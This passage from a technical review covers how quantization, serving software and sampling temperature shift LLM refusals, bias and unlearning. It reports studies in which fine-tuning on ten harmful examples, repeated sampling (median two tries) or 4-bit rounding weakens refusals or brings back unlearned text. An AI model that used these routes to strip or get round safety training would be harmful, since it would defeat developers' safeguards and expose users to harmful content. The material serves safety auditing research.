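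The researchers changed one thing at a time. They restarted the server with identical settings, switched to another serving engine, raised the batch size from 1 to 8, and swapped the kernel for one type of layer. The version of the transformers library they used selected this kernel based only on which other packages were installed, without showing the user which one was running. They then compared each quantized build with the BF16 model in the same engine.

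| What changed | Flips out of 2,400, Clef-flash (9B) | Flips out of 2,400, Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to Q8_0 (8-bit) | 21 | 25 |
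| BF16 to FP8 (8-bit) | 51 | 39 |
| BF16 to Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 to NVFP4 (4-bit) | 139 | 136 |

Quantization to 4 bits had a clear effect, changing 3.5% to 5.8% of the decisions, about four to seven times as many as the largest other source of variation on the same model. At 8 bits, whether the effect stands out depends on the format and the comparison. FP8 changed more decisions than any source other than quantization on both models. Q8_0 changed barely more than a restart of the NVFP4 build, but that restart is not a natural baseline for an 8-bit model in another engine. Restarting Q8_0's own engine changed no decisions, and by that comparison the effect of Q8_0 is small but real. On the larger model, it can't be distinguished from the effect of switching the BF16 model to llama.cpp.

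The researchers wrote down five predictions before analysing the quantization results. Two failed, and in both they had underestimated the effect of 8-bit quantization. They had expected FP8 to flip no more decisions than a restart, and a change of engine to matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization.

Restarting vLLM changed a different number of decisions each time. A third run of the 27-billion-parameter NVFP4 build differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22, so one repeat could have understated the variation fivefold. The three runs differed from the original BF16 reference on nearly the same number of decisions (137, 139 and 137), though not on exactly the same ones.

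Flips were concentrated on questions where the reference was unsure. In the smaller model, as the previous section described, these made up 16.3% of the questions and accounted for 86% of NVFP4's flips. In the larger model, they made up 17.7% of the questions and accounted for 79% of NVFP4's flips. On the 19,233 questions where the larger model's reference was at least 90% confident, NVFP4 flipped 28 answers and neither 8-bit build flipped any.

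Most of the changes did not show up in the accuracy score. The larger model's Q4_K_M build answered 1,000 of the full set of 31,275 questions differently. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so the score fell by only six questions.

The task closest to refusal asks the model to recognise requests that fit none of the listed options. The smaller model's 4-bit builds changed the answer on 2.0% to 2.6% of these requests, but on only 0.2% of requests that fit an option. The changes went in both directions, so the share of requests fitting no option that the model recognised didn't fall measurably. If refusals behave like this, the decision to decline could be less stable than the choice among ordinary answers, though one task is weak evidence for that.

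The two models come from one family, and all the tests ran on one machine with fairly new FP8 and NVFP4 software. The models also produce each decision in a single step, unlike a chat model, so the flip counts don't apply directly to written replies.

### Reproducing the reference bit for bit

Most of the variation depends on the configuration, so someone who knows the configuration should be able to reproduce the result exactly. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this by writing a program that imitates NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. The program was meant to let inspectors check what a data centre had computed, for example under an international agreement on AI.

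The program reproduces every rounding step. For matrix multiplication, it matches the order of the additions and the point at which the tensor cores cut off digits. For exponentials, it looks up the GPU's exact output in a 4-gigabyte table covering every 32-bit input. It also needs a list of the kernels that NVIDIA's library selects for each matrix shape.

For the feed-forward part of a layer in Qwen3-4B, the program's results matched those of the L40, L40S, A100 and H100 bit for bit. For the attention part, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in a test with 4,000 tokens. Cankaya checked the entire model only on the A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens, and again found no differences. The program failed mainly on short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's library sometimes used a proprietary kernel that the program didn't cover. In one test with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the outputs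 of one matrix multiplication differed.

Exact reproduction requires a record of:

- the type of GPU
- the weights in the format in which they were deployed
- the parallel layout
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at every step

It also requires software without atomic additions. An evaluator who runs the model can log all of this. A customer using a company's online service usually can't, because the batch size depends on other customers' requests.

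To make results identical across GPUs, Cooper and colleagues used the same order of addition for each matrix shape. They kept the weights in BF16 but did the arithmetic in FP32, outside the tensor cores. The matrix multiplications they tested matched bit for bit on the A100, L40S and H100. Across all the models and benchmarks, replies still differed on one problem, because of an attention kernel they hadn't replaced.

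Both methods make an evaluation repeatable, which helps when someone has to check a disputed result. But repeating a test on one configuration doesn't show what the model does on others. The model may refuse a borderline request on an A100 but answer it on an H100, and a reproducible test run only on the A100 wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a preprint, measured how often refusals vary. It tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, and it fell to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal.

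Much of this variation comes from random sampling. At temperature 1, the five replies to the same request had different labels for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the range was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy replies to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation in greedy replies to floating-point differences in batched processing.

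Some of the greedy flips come from the judge, which ran with random sampling. For Qwen, it gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests with identical replies, or 5.8%, and to 72 of the 722 requests whose replies varied, or 10.0%. If the judge was equally inconsistent on both groups, it caused more than half of Qwen's greedy flips. For Llama, it was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 requests with identical replies, so changes in the replies probably caused most of Llama's flips.

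Most of the unstable requests were among the less dangerous ones. For Llama, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests but none of the 15 self-harm requests fell below Larsen's stability threshold, which required at least 16 of the 20 replies to have the same label. These models seem to have a less definite standard for harm in copyright cases, which would put more of those requests near the border between refusing and complying.

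A single greedy reply from Llama matched the majority label of its five greedy replies on 98.7% of the requests. At temperature 1, a single reply matched the majority label on 90.3%. An attacker can also repeat a request, and among the combinations of model and request that produced at least one compliant reply, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

Sampling also increases churn. If a model complies with a request with probability q, two independent replies get different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). For a request it complies with 10% of the time, that is 18%, even on the same model and hardware. With sampling on, a reference compared with itself could produce as many flips as Kaya's 8-bit builds did against their references, so a test of a new build needs a second run of the reference, scored by the same judge.

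## Refusal tests on quantized models

Most of the evidence on refusals comes from auditors who run the same harmful prompts on a 16-bit model and its quantized builds, have a judge label the replies, and compare the refusal rates. The results range from no measurable change to the loss of more than half of a model's refusals, even among builds from the same quantizer.

Results have conflicted since the first audits. Hong, Duan and colleagues studied GPTQ, AWQ and other compression methods in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), they found that compression could weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested models on harmful requests with random edits, such as deleted characters. Rounding weights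 and activations to 8 bits left safety about the same, while rounding the weights to 4 bits tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3. Model size mattered more; the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 was 23.2% less safe than the 1.5-billion version.

### The safest quantizer depends on the model

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantizers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. AWQ and QUIK round weights to evenly spaced values, but QUIK leaves the most important groups unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM are vector quantizers, which replace several weights at once with one entry from a table.

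The researchers used two sets of prompts, XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in English, and OpenSafetyMini, a harder selection of 1,067 of them. To build OpenSafetyMini, they had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model would be to decline each XSafety question, repeating the estimate ten times. They dropped questions with an average below 50 out of 100 and reviewed the rest by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that a language model, Gemma 2 27B, judged safe.

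| Build | Llama, XSafety | Llama, OpenSafetyMini | Mistral, XSafety | Mistral, OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reference | 93.8 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93.2 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.2 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 89.3 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 85.1 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 91.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 77.9 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit quantizer for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. With 1,067 prompts, the difference between two independent safe-reply rates of this size has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.8 points, so sampling error could explain AWQ's loss of 1.7 points but not QUIK's loss of 8.4 points on Mistral. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model less safe, since Llama gave more safe replies with AQLM at 2 bits than with QUIP# at 4 bits.

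Losses were usually larger on harder prompts. Llama's AWQ build lost 0.6 points on XSafety and 3.6 on OpenSafetyMini, the harder set. The flip model predicts this if the harder set has more prompts near the border between refusing and complying.

Human labelers judged 90.6% of Llama's replies safe before 2-bit QUIP# quantization and 78.8% after it. About half of the drop came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and most of the rest from gibberish and repetition, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

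The researchers also ran SafetyBench, which tests knowledge of safety with multiple-choice questions. As a check, they included an "abliterated" Llama, a version altered to stop it refusing. It gave only 63.3% safe replies on OpenSafetyMini but scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the unaltered model. A multiple-choice test can therefore fail to detect even the deliberate removal of refusals.

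Other measurements showed hardly any change at 4 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) used the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.9% to 6.2% with AWQ and 6.1% with GPTQ, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 16.0% to 17.5% with AWQ. The original models' rates had standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.3 points, so all of these changes could be noise.

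### Training during quantization

Some quantizers also train the model on supplied text to recover accuracy lost to rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of text affects safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Before quantization, Llama complied with 0.3% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set, and Gemma complied with 9.2%.

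Three of their quantizers involve training. AQLM fine-tunes the model after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with rounding in place, and QLoRA trains small matrices added to a rounded model. Each quantizer used one of three sets of ten examples. The first contained ordinary conversations, the second harmless-looking instructions with replies that teach the model to obey, and the third harmful instructions with harmful replies. The attack success rates for Llama, in percent, were:

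| Quantizer | 8-bit, ordinary text | 4-bit, ordinary text | 4-bit, indirectly harmful text | 4-bit, directly harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

(The paper's text gives a few different figures, such as 83.7% instead of 71.2% for LLM-QAT, but the pattern is the same.)

Training on just ten bad examples removed most of the model's refusals. Even training on ordinary text raised the rate of unsafe responses from 0.3% to at least 15%. Training probably weakened the refusals more than rounding did, because the 8-bit builds were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, although 8-bit rounding is 17 times finer over the same range. Chen and colleagues note that even light fine-tuning can weaken the refusals of a full-precision model. Separating the two effects would require testing a 16-bit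 model trained on the same ten examples.

Rounding seems to matter more below 4 bits. With ordinary text, the attack success rate for AQLM models rose only 1.4 points from 8 to 4 bits, but reached 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits.

AWQ involves no training, so the researchers attacked those builds by varying the sampling settings. Quantization explains only part of the reported increase from 0.3% to 42.4% for 4-bit Llama, because the same attack succeeded 18.2% to 29.8% of the time on the 16-bit model, depending on the settings. With matched settings, 4-bit AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma. The 8-bit AWQ build of Llama added nearly as much, 3.4 to 15.9 points, which is surprising if rounding error is the cause.

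### Patching a quantized model

Q-resafe is also the name of a method for restoring the lost refusals. It trains the build to prefer the replies of the original model:

1. Give both models the same prompts. Treat the original's reply, y⁺, as the better one and the build's reply, y⁻, as the worse one. Nobody has to label them.
2. Score the importance of each weight w as |w · ∂L/∂w|, averaged over the prompts, where L is smaller the more probable the model finds a reply. Select the share τ of weights with the highest scores, and repeat the selection every 1,000 training steps.
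3. Train only the selected weights with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse replies.
4. Round the changes to the build's number format and add them to its weights.

For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log S( β · log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability before the patch, and S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how far the patch may move the model from its starting point.

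On a 4-bit build of Llama-2, the Q-resafe patch cut attack success from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours of GPU time when it updated the top 60% of weights (τ = 60%). Attack success was 5.5% when it updated the top 40% and 13.9% when it updated the top 20%. These results don't strongly support Chen and colleagues' description of the safety-critical weights as a small portion of the model. On a build from LLM-QAT, ordinary DPO worked about as well as Q-resafe, reducing attack success to 1.5% compared with 1.6%, but it took 9.6 hours instead of 1.2. Selecting weights thus seems to save time more than it improves safety.

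The AWQ version omits the training. It keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4 bits. At a temperature of 0.95, its attack success rate was 30.6%, close to the original model's 29.8% and well below plain AWQ's 37.1%. But if 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits, the model averages about 11 bits per weight, which loses much of the memory saving.

Scores on two general tests of usefulness changed little after the patch. But attack success was the only safety measure, so the results don't rule out an increase in over-refusal. A patched model is also a new build with its own rounding error, so a deployer would need to repeat the refusal tests and add one for over-refusal.

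### Quality scores that miss lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, a June 2026 preprint by Kadadekar, tests whether a deployer can skip safety tests on a build that still writes well. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, including the reference builds. The six models have 1 to 7 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.2, Mistral, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The formats include AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits and llama.cpp formats down to 2 bits. The safety tests cover refusals on AdvBench, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

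Kadadekar measured quality with three automatic scores. BERTScore compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L measures the word sequences they share, and the third measures coherence. He called a build a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10. The last column of the table shows how many builds he rejected after all the safety checks.

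| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate, by judge (points) | Hidden dangers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1, and 1 borderline | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 | 5 |

The worst cases were the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B. On a second, direct measure of refusal, they lost 61.8 and 68.2 points, while their quality, measured by BERTScore, rose by more than 8 points. Anyone who checked only quality would have approved them. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so a quality check would have caught the problem.

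A quality score rates how good an answer is and ignores whether the model should have given it, so there is no strong reason to expect quality and safety scores to rise and fall together. In Kadadekar's data, each of the 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Each correlation is based on only a few builds, so its sign is uncertain. The hidden dangers are better evidence against using quality scores in place of safety tests. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that quality scores also missed losses of safety when only the cache was rounded.

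The small changes in the upper half of the table may be sampling noise. Almost all the reported changes are whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each refusal rate comes from 220 prompts. A change of 2.7 points would then be a net change of six replies. If the reference refuses 80% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is 3.8 points. The Q4_K_M results are therefore compatible with no change or with a loss of several points.

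The comparison between formats is also imperfect, because Kadadekar combined earlier tests of llama.cpp builds with newer tests of AWQ and GPTQ builds, which belong to a different software ecosystem. Some of the large gap between Q4_K_M and AWQ could come from the software or the way it formats prompts. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which appears to come from the same project, also lists an 8-bit build as the baseline for 7-billion-parameter models, so the changes reported for those models would leave out any effect of going from 16 to 8 bits.

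The choice of judge had little effect on the main result. Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. None of the hidden dangers changed category. Searching for refusal phrases was much less reliable. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the phrase search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

### Screening by the wording of refusals

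A model that refuses reliably tends to open its refusals the same way. Kadadekar noticed that the openings became more varied in builds that refused less often. The share of distinct openings had a correlation of −0.78 with the change in refusals. He turned this into a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which combines the changes in four features between reference and build:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
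- the share of distinct openings
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly they are spread
- the average length of a refusal

RTSI = Σ_i w_i φ_i

Here φ_i is the size of the change in feature i, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. The weight w_i is proportional to how strongly the feature correlates with lost refusals. Builds that score below 0.10 count as low risk, and the rest go to full safety testing.

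The screen flagged all ten hidden and borderline dangers for testing and classed 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk. The share of distinct openings alone would have caught nine of the ten. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's catch rate extends down to 72%.

The screen was tested on the same 45 builds used to set its weights and scaling, which made the test easy. Kadadekar refitted the weights 45 times, leaving out a different build each time, and the screen again caught all ten. But he had chosen the four features and the cutoff of 0.10 after seeing all the builds. He therefore advises recalibrating the screen on a small set of matched prompts before using it with other models or software. The scaling alone makes recalibration necessary, because φ_i depends on the largest change among the builds in the set.

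The index may also save only a little work. Computing it requires the build's replies to harmful prompts, and a deployer who has those replies only needs to label them to complete a basic refusal test.

### Precision and temperature together

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion about 4-bit models in their June preprint, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six judge models labeled about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

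For seven of the nine models, attack success was no higher at 4 bits than at 16 bits. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization. Attack success against it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This fits the flip model if weakly trained models have more prompts near the border. Prasad and Pal suggest that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

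Temperature mostly affected consistency. In vulnerable models, it made decisions much less stable, with a flip rate of up to 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen found a similar pattern in unquantized models. Replies varied most at temperature 1, but the compliance rate was lowest there, at 3.0%. He suggests that some replies may have been too incoherent to be useful to the person asking.

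Combining low precision with high temperature was usually no worse than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal's index of compounding, which is negative when the combined effect is smaller than the sum, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. This still doesn't show that a build tested with greedy decoding will refuse consistently at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal recommend sampling several replies to each prompt and reporting how often the label changes.

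### Broken replies and chat formats

A lower attack success rate indicates a safer model only if the model still produces valid output. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that quantizing Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights, cut its unsafe replies from 6.9% to zero. Its safe replies also fell to zero, because 99.8% of its output was invalid. This build would have ranked safest in an audit that reported only attack success.

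Milder damage can affect the chat format. Chat models depend on markers in the text that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and their safety training uses the same markers. If a build responds to them less reliably, it may continue the user's text instead of answering it, and its refusals may weaken too. Kaya cites *Quantization breaks the format*, a paper on this problem in compressed models on phones and other devices.

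A faulty chat template can also stop a quantized model from refusing, even if its weights are intact. To find out whether the template or the weights are at fault, an auditor can run the 16-bit weights with the quantized build's software and template. If the refusals return, the quantized weights caused the problem.

### Why the audits disagree

Chimeraforge lists Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits per weight and AWQ and GPTQ at about 4.0, which may explain part of the gap between Q4_K_M and the other two in Kadadekar's results. But bit count can't explain why AWQ did so much damage there and so little in Prasad and Pal's study. The strength of the original safety training doesn't fully explain it either, because the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B must have refused at least 68% of the prompts for its GPTQ build to lose 68 percentage points. The two studies also used different models, prompts and judges, and AWQ builds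 of the same model can differ in group size and in the sample text used to choose the scales.

The choice of prompts matters partly because quantizers tend to fail on the same inputs. Chang and colleagues found that the errors of different 3- and 4-bit methods had an average correlation of 0.82 on ordinary web text. If that holds for harmful requests, a test set with few prompts sensitive to quantization will make every quantizer look safe, and a different set could make them all look dangerous.

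Judge error can also hide a shift or create one. Suppose the judge detects a share d of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If the true harmful rate is p, the measured rate is

d·p + f·(1 − p)

If a judge detects 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a true rise of 10 points in the harmful-reply rate is measured as 5.8 points. If the quantized model writes in a plainer style and the judge now detects 70% of its harmful replies, the measured rate rises by 3 points when the true rate is 30%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. Many of the changes reported at 4 bits are no larger than 3 points.

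Most of these audits publish rates without counting how many prompts flipped from refusal to compliance and how many flipped back. A net rise of ten harmful replies could therefore come from ten flips toward compliance and none back, which would be strong evidence of a shift, or from 40 toward compliance and 30 back, which could easily be chance.

Single examples are even harder to interpret. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression systematically weakens a model's safeguards, and illustrates this with a request that a model refused at 16 bits and answered in NF4. An auditor can probably find such a request for almost any 4-bit build, even one whose overall refusal rate hasn't changed, so the example is weak evidence of whether refusals become more or less common on average.

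None of these audits can isolate the cause of a change in refusal rates. A quantized build may differ from its reference in rounding error, training text, software and chat template, and the audit measures their combined effect. Even if only the rounding differs, we can't tell from the rates whether the quantizer damaged something specific to refusals or whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Researchers need a control with random noise, like the one in Kaya's experiments, to answer that and to explain why some models refuse less after quantization and others more.

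Most of the models in these audits are also small and open. The largest had 7 billion parameters in the Kadadekar and Q-resafe studies and 8 billion in Kharinaev's, and Kadadekar says that his results are not evidence about models with 13 or 70 billion. Studies of related questions have tested larger models, with up to 31 billion parameters in Ferrara's bias tests and 72 billion in the cache study by Xu and colleagues. If refusals follow the pattern of the reward models, they will be more stable in larger chat models. Outside auditors can't run this kind of test on the biggest closed models unless the developer gives them access to both the 16-bit reference and the build it serves.

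## Bias, unlearned knowledge and internal signals after quantization

A build that still refuses harmful requests after quantization can change in other ways that matter for safety. It may answer ordinary questions with stereotypes or reproduce text that its developer trained it to forget. Tests of these properties sometimes give different results from refusal tests on the same build.

### Stereotypes in open-ended replies

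In the July 2026 preprint *QuantiBias*, Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits per weight and in builds down to about one bit. He calculated the precision from the files instead of relying on their labels. The "4-bit" build averaged 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" build averaged 2.8.

Each build answered harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The main test consisted of 320 free-text requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, on subjects such as religion, gender and disability. A reply to any of them could include a stereotype that the request didn't ask for. In one Japanese reply, the one-bit build wrote that a tidy appearance shows responsibility, a claim the 4-bit build declined to make.

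Two judge models scored the free text: Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the model under test, and Claude Sonnet 5, from another company. The table gives percentages. The models' reasoning mode was off for the free-text test.

| Test | 16-bit | "4-bit" | "2-bit" | "1-bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
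| BBQ, correct answers | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| General knowledge, correct answers | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Stereotyped replies, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotyped replies, Qwen3-8B as judge | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5 found a stereotype in about a quarter of the open-ended replies, but an auditor who ran only the refusal tests and BBQ would find nothing wrong with any of these builds.

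This doesn't show that quantization caused the stereotypes. Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model, so there is no reference rate. He also screened five families of smaller models. Claude Sonnet 5 put their rates at 20% to 30%, and no family changed measurably between 8 and 2 bits. Since 8-bit builds are usually close to their references, the 16-bit models probably produce unprompted stereotypes about as often. Ferrara calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization in the paper's abstract, but in the conclusion he leaves open whether the rate rises.

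A separate test, CEB, gives better evidence of a rise in bias. The share of biased replies rose from 13.5% in the 4-bit build to 23.0% in the 2-bit build according to the independent judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% according to Qwen3-8B, with about 960 replies per build. The one-bit build scored higher still, but it comes from a separately built low-precision model, so rounding isn't the only difference.

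Reasoning before answering cut the stereotype rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 4.2% to 2.3% at 4 bits and from 7.8% to 3.0% at one bit. On Gemma-4-31B it made no difference at 4 bits (18 of 480 replies were stereotyped with or without it) and almost none at 2 bits, although the model wrote thousands of characters of reasoning. Qwen3-8B judged the replies behind all of these rates. In a smaller comparison, its scores were uncorrelated with those of two outside judges, which agreed with each other on 85% of replies. The benefit on Qwen3.6-27B therefore needs checking with another judge.

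The stereotypes were mostly moderate. Qwen3-8B had flagged 48 one-bit replies, and an outside judge rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. Of these, 33 scored at least 2, meaning that they stated a generalization about a group, and none scored 4. Ten scored 0, so about a fifth of the flags were probably false alarms.

### An explanation by margins

Ferrara explains the contrast with the flip model. Let m be the lead of an unbiased continuation over a stereotyped one, and ρ(m) the distribution of that lead over prompts. With b bits per weight, the expected rate of stereotyped replies is

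R(b) = ∫ ρ(m) Φ(−m/σ(b)) dm, with σ(b) proportional to 2^(−b)

Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests and picking the unbiased option but seldom rewards leaving a stereotype out of an essay, so the first two behaviours should have wider margins than the third. Each bit removed doubles the noise, so a behaviour with half the margin needs one more bit to be equally stable. Quantizers may increase this difference in stability because they select which weights to protect based on sample text, usually chat and code, that rarely involves stereotypes.

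The paper calls this an account, "not a proof". It doesn't measure the margins, and its curve rests on three points scored by Qwen3-8B. By the formula, the noise grows more than fivefold between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds, yet the rate measured by Claude Sonnet 5 rose by only 2.9 points. Many replies could have flipped in both directions and cancelled out in the rate, but the paper doesn't report flips. Flips could also have cancelled out in the flat BBQ scores. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), whom Ferrara cites, found that 3-bit quantization made 6% to 21% of previously unbiased BBQ answers stereotyped.

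### Unlearned text that returns

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text, such as a copyrighted book or someone's private data. Developers use it because retraining from scratch costs too much. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025).

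The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training to make the text to be forgotten less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as the worse reply in a variant of DPO. Either method can ruin the rest of the model, so developers usually add a constraint that preserves its knowledge of other text. With such constraints, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 8-bit results were close to those at full precision.

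The table shows scores on questions about the news articles. In both unlearned models, the constraint kept the predictions on retained articles close to the original model's.

| Model | Forgotten articles, full precision | Forgotten articles, 4-bit | Retained articles, full precision | Retained articles, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the forgotten articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
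| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers train in steps roughly a tenth the usual size or smaller to protect the model's other knowledge. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24. On the 4-bit grid used earlier, where values are 0.1 apart, both round to 0.2, so the change disappears. On the 8-bit grid, where values are about 0.006 apart, they round to different numbers. If most weights round to the same values as they did before unlearning, the 4-bit unlearned model is nearly a copy of the 4-bit original.

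Results on the retained articles support this explanation. Gradient ascent had damaged the model's knowledge of them, and rounding restored most of it, raising the score from 23.1 to 45.8. General damage from rounding would have lowered that score further.

Some of the unlearning can still survive, because a weight close to a rounding boundary needs only a small change to cross it. If the changes average a hundredth of a step, about one weight in a hundred crosses a boundary and moves by a whole step, so the 4-bit model gets a few large changes instead of many small ones.

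The 83% figure depends on the baseline. For gradient ascent on the novels, Zhang and colleagues report that 89% of the knowledge remained at 4 bits. That matches the unlearned model's score for reciting the text, 75.6, divided by the 4-bit original's 85.3. Dividing by the full-precision original's 99.8 instead gives 76%, and with that baseline the average over all the constrained methods is about 56%. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 13% to 54% for the news articles in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, which matches the recitation scores divided by the full-precision original's.

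A model retrained without the articles still answers some questions about them, probably from general knowledge, so the right target for unlearning is that model's score rather than zero. But the 4-bit unlearned models in the table score much closer to the 4-bit original than to the retrained model.

### Replications and repairs

Later studies found the effect in some cases but not others. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that scores on questions about forgotten text rose from 2.1 to 30.3 when NPO models were quantized to 4 bits, but that the removal of hazardous knowledge was more stable. It measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose developers had withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions. Two models scored about the same on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning,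 so the public set is a reasonable proxy for the underlying knowledge. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, also found that hazardous knowledge stayed removed at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general usefulness at 4 bits.

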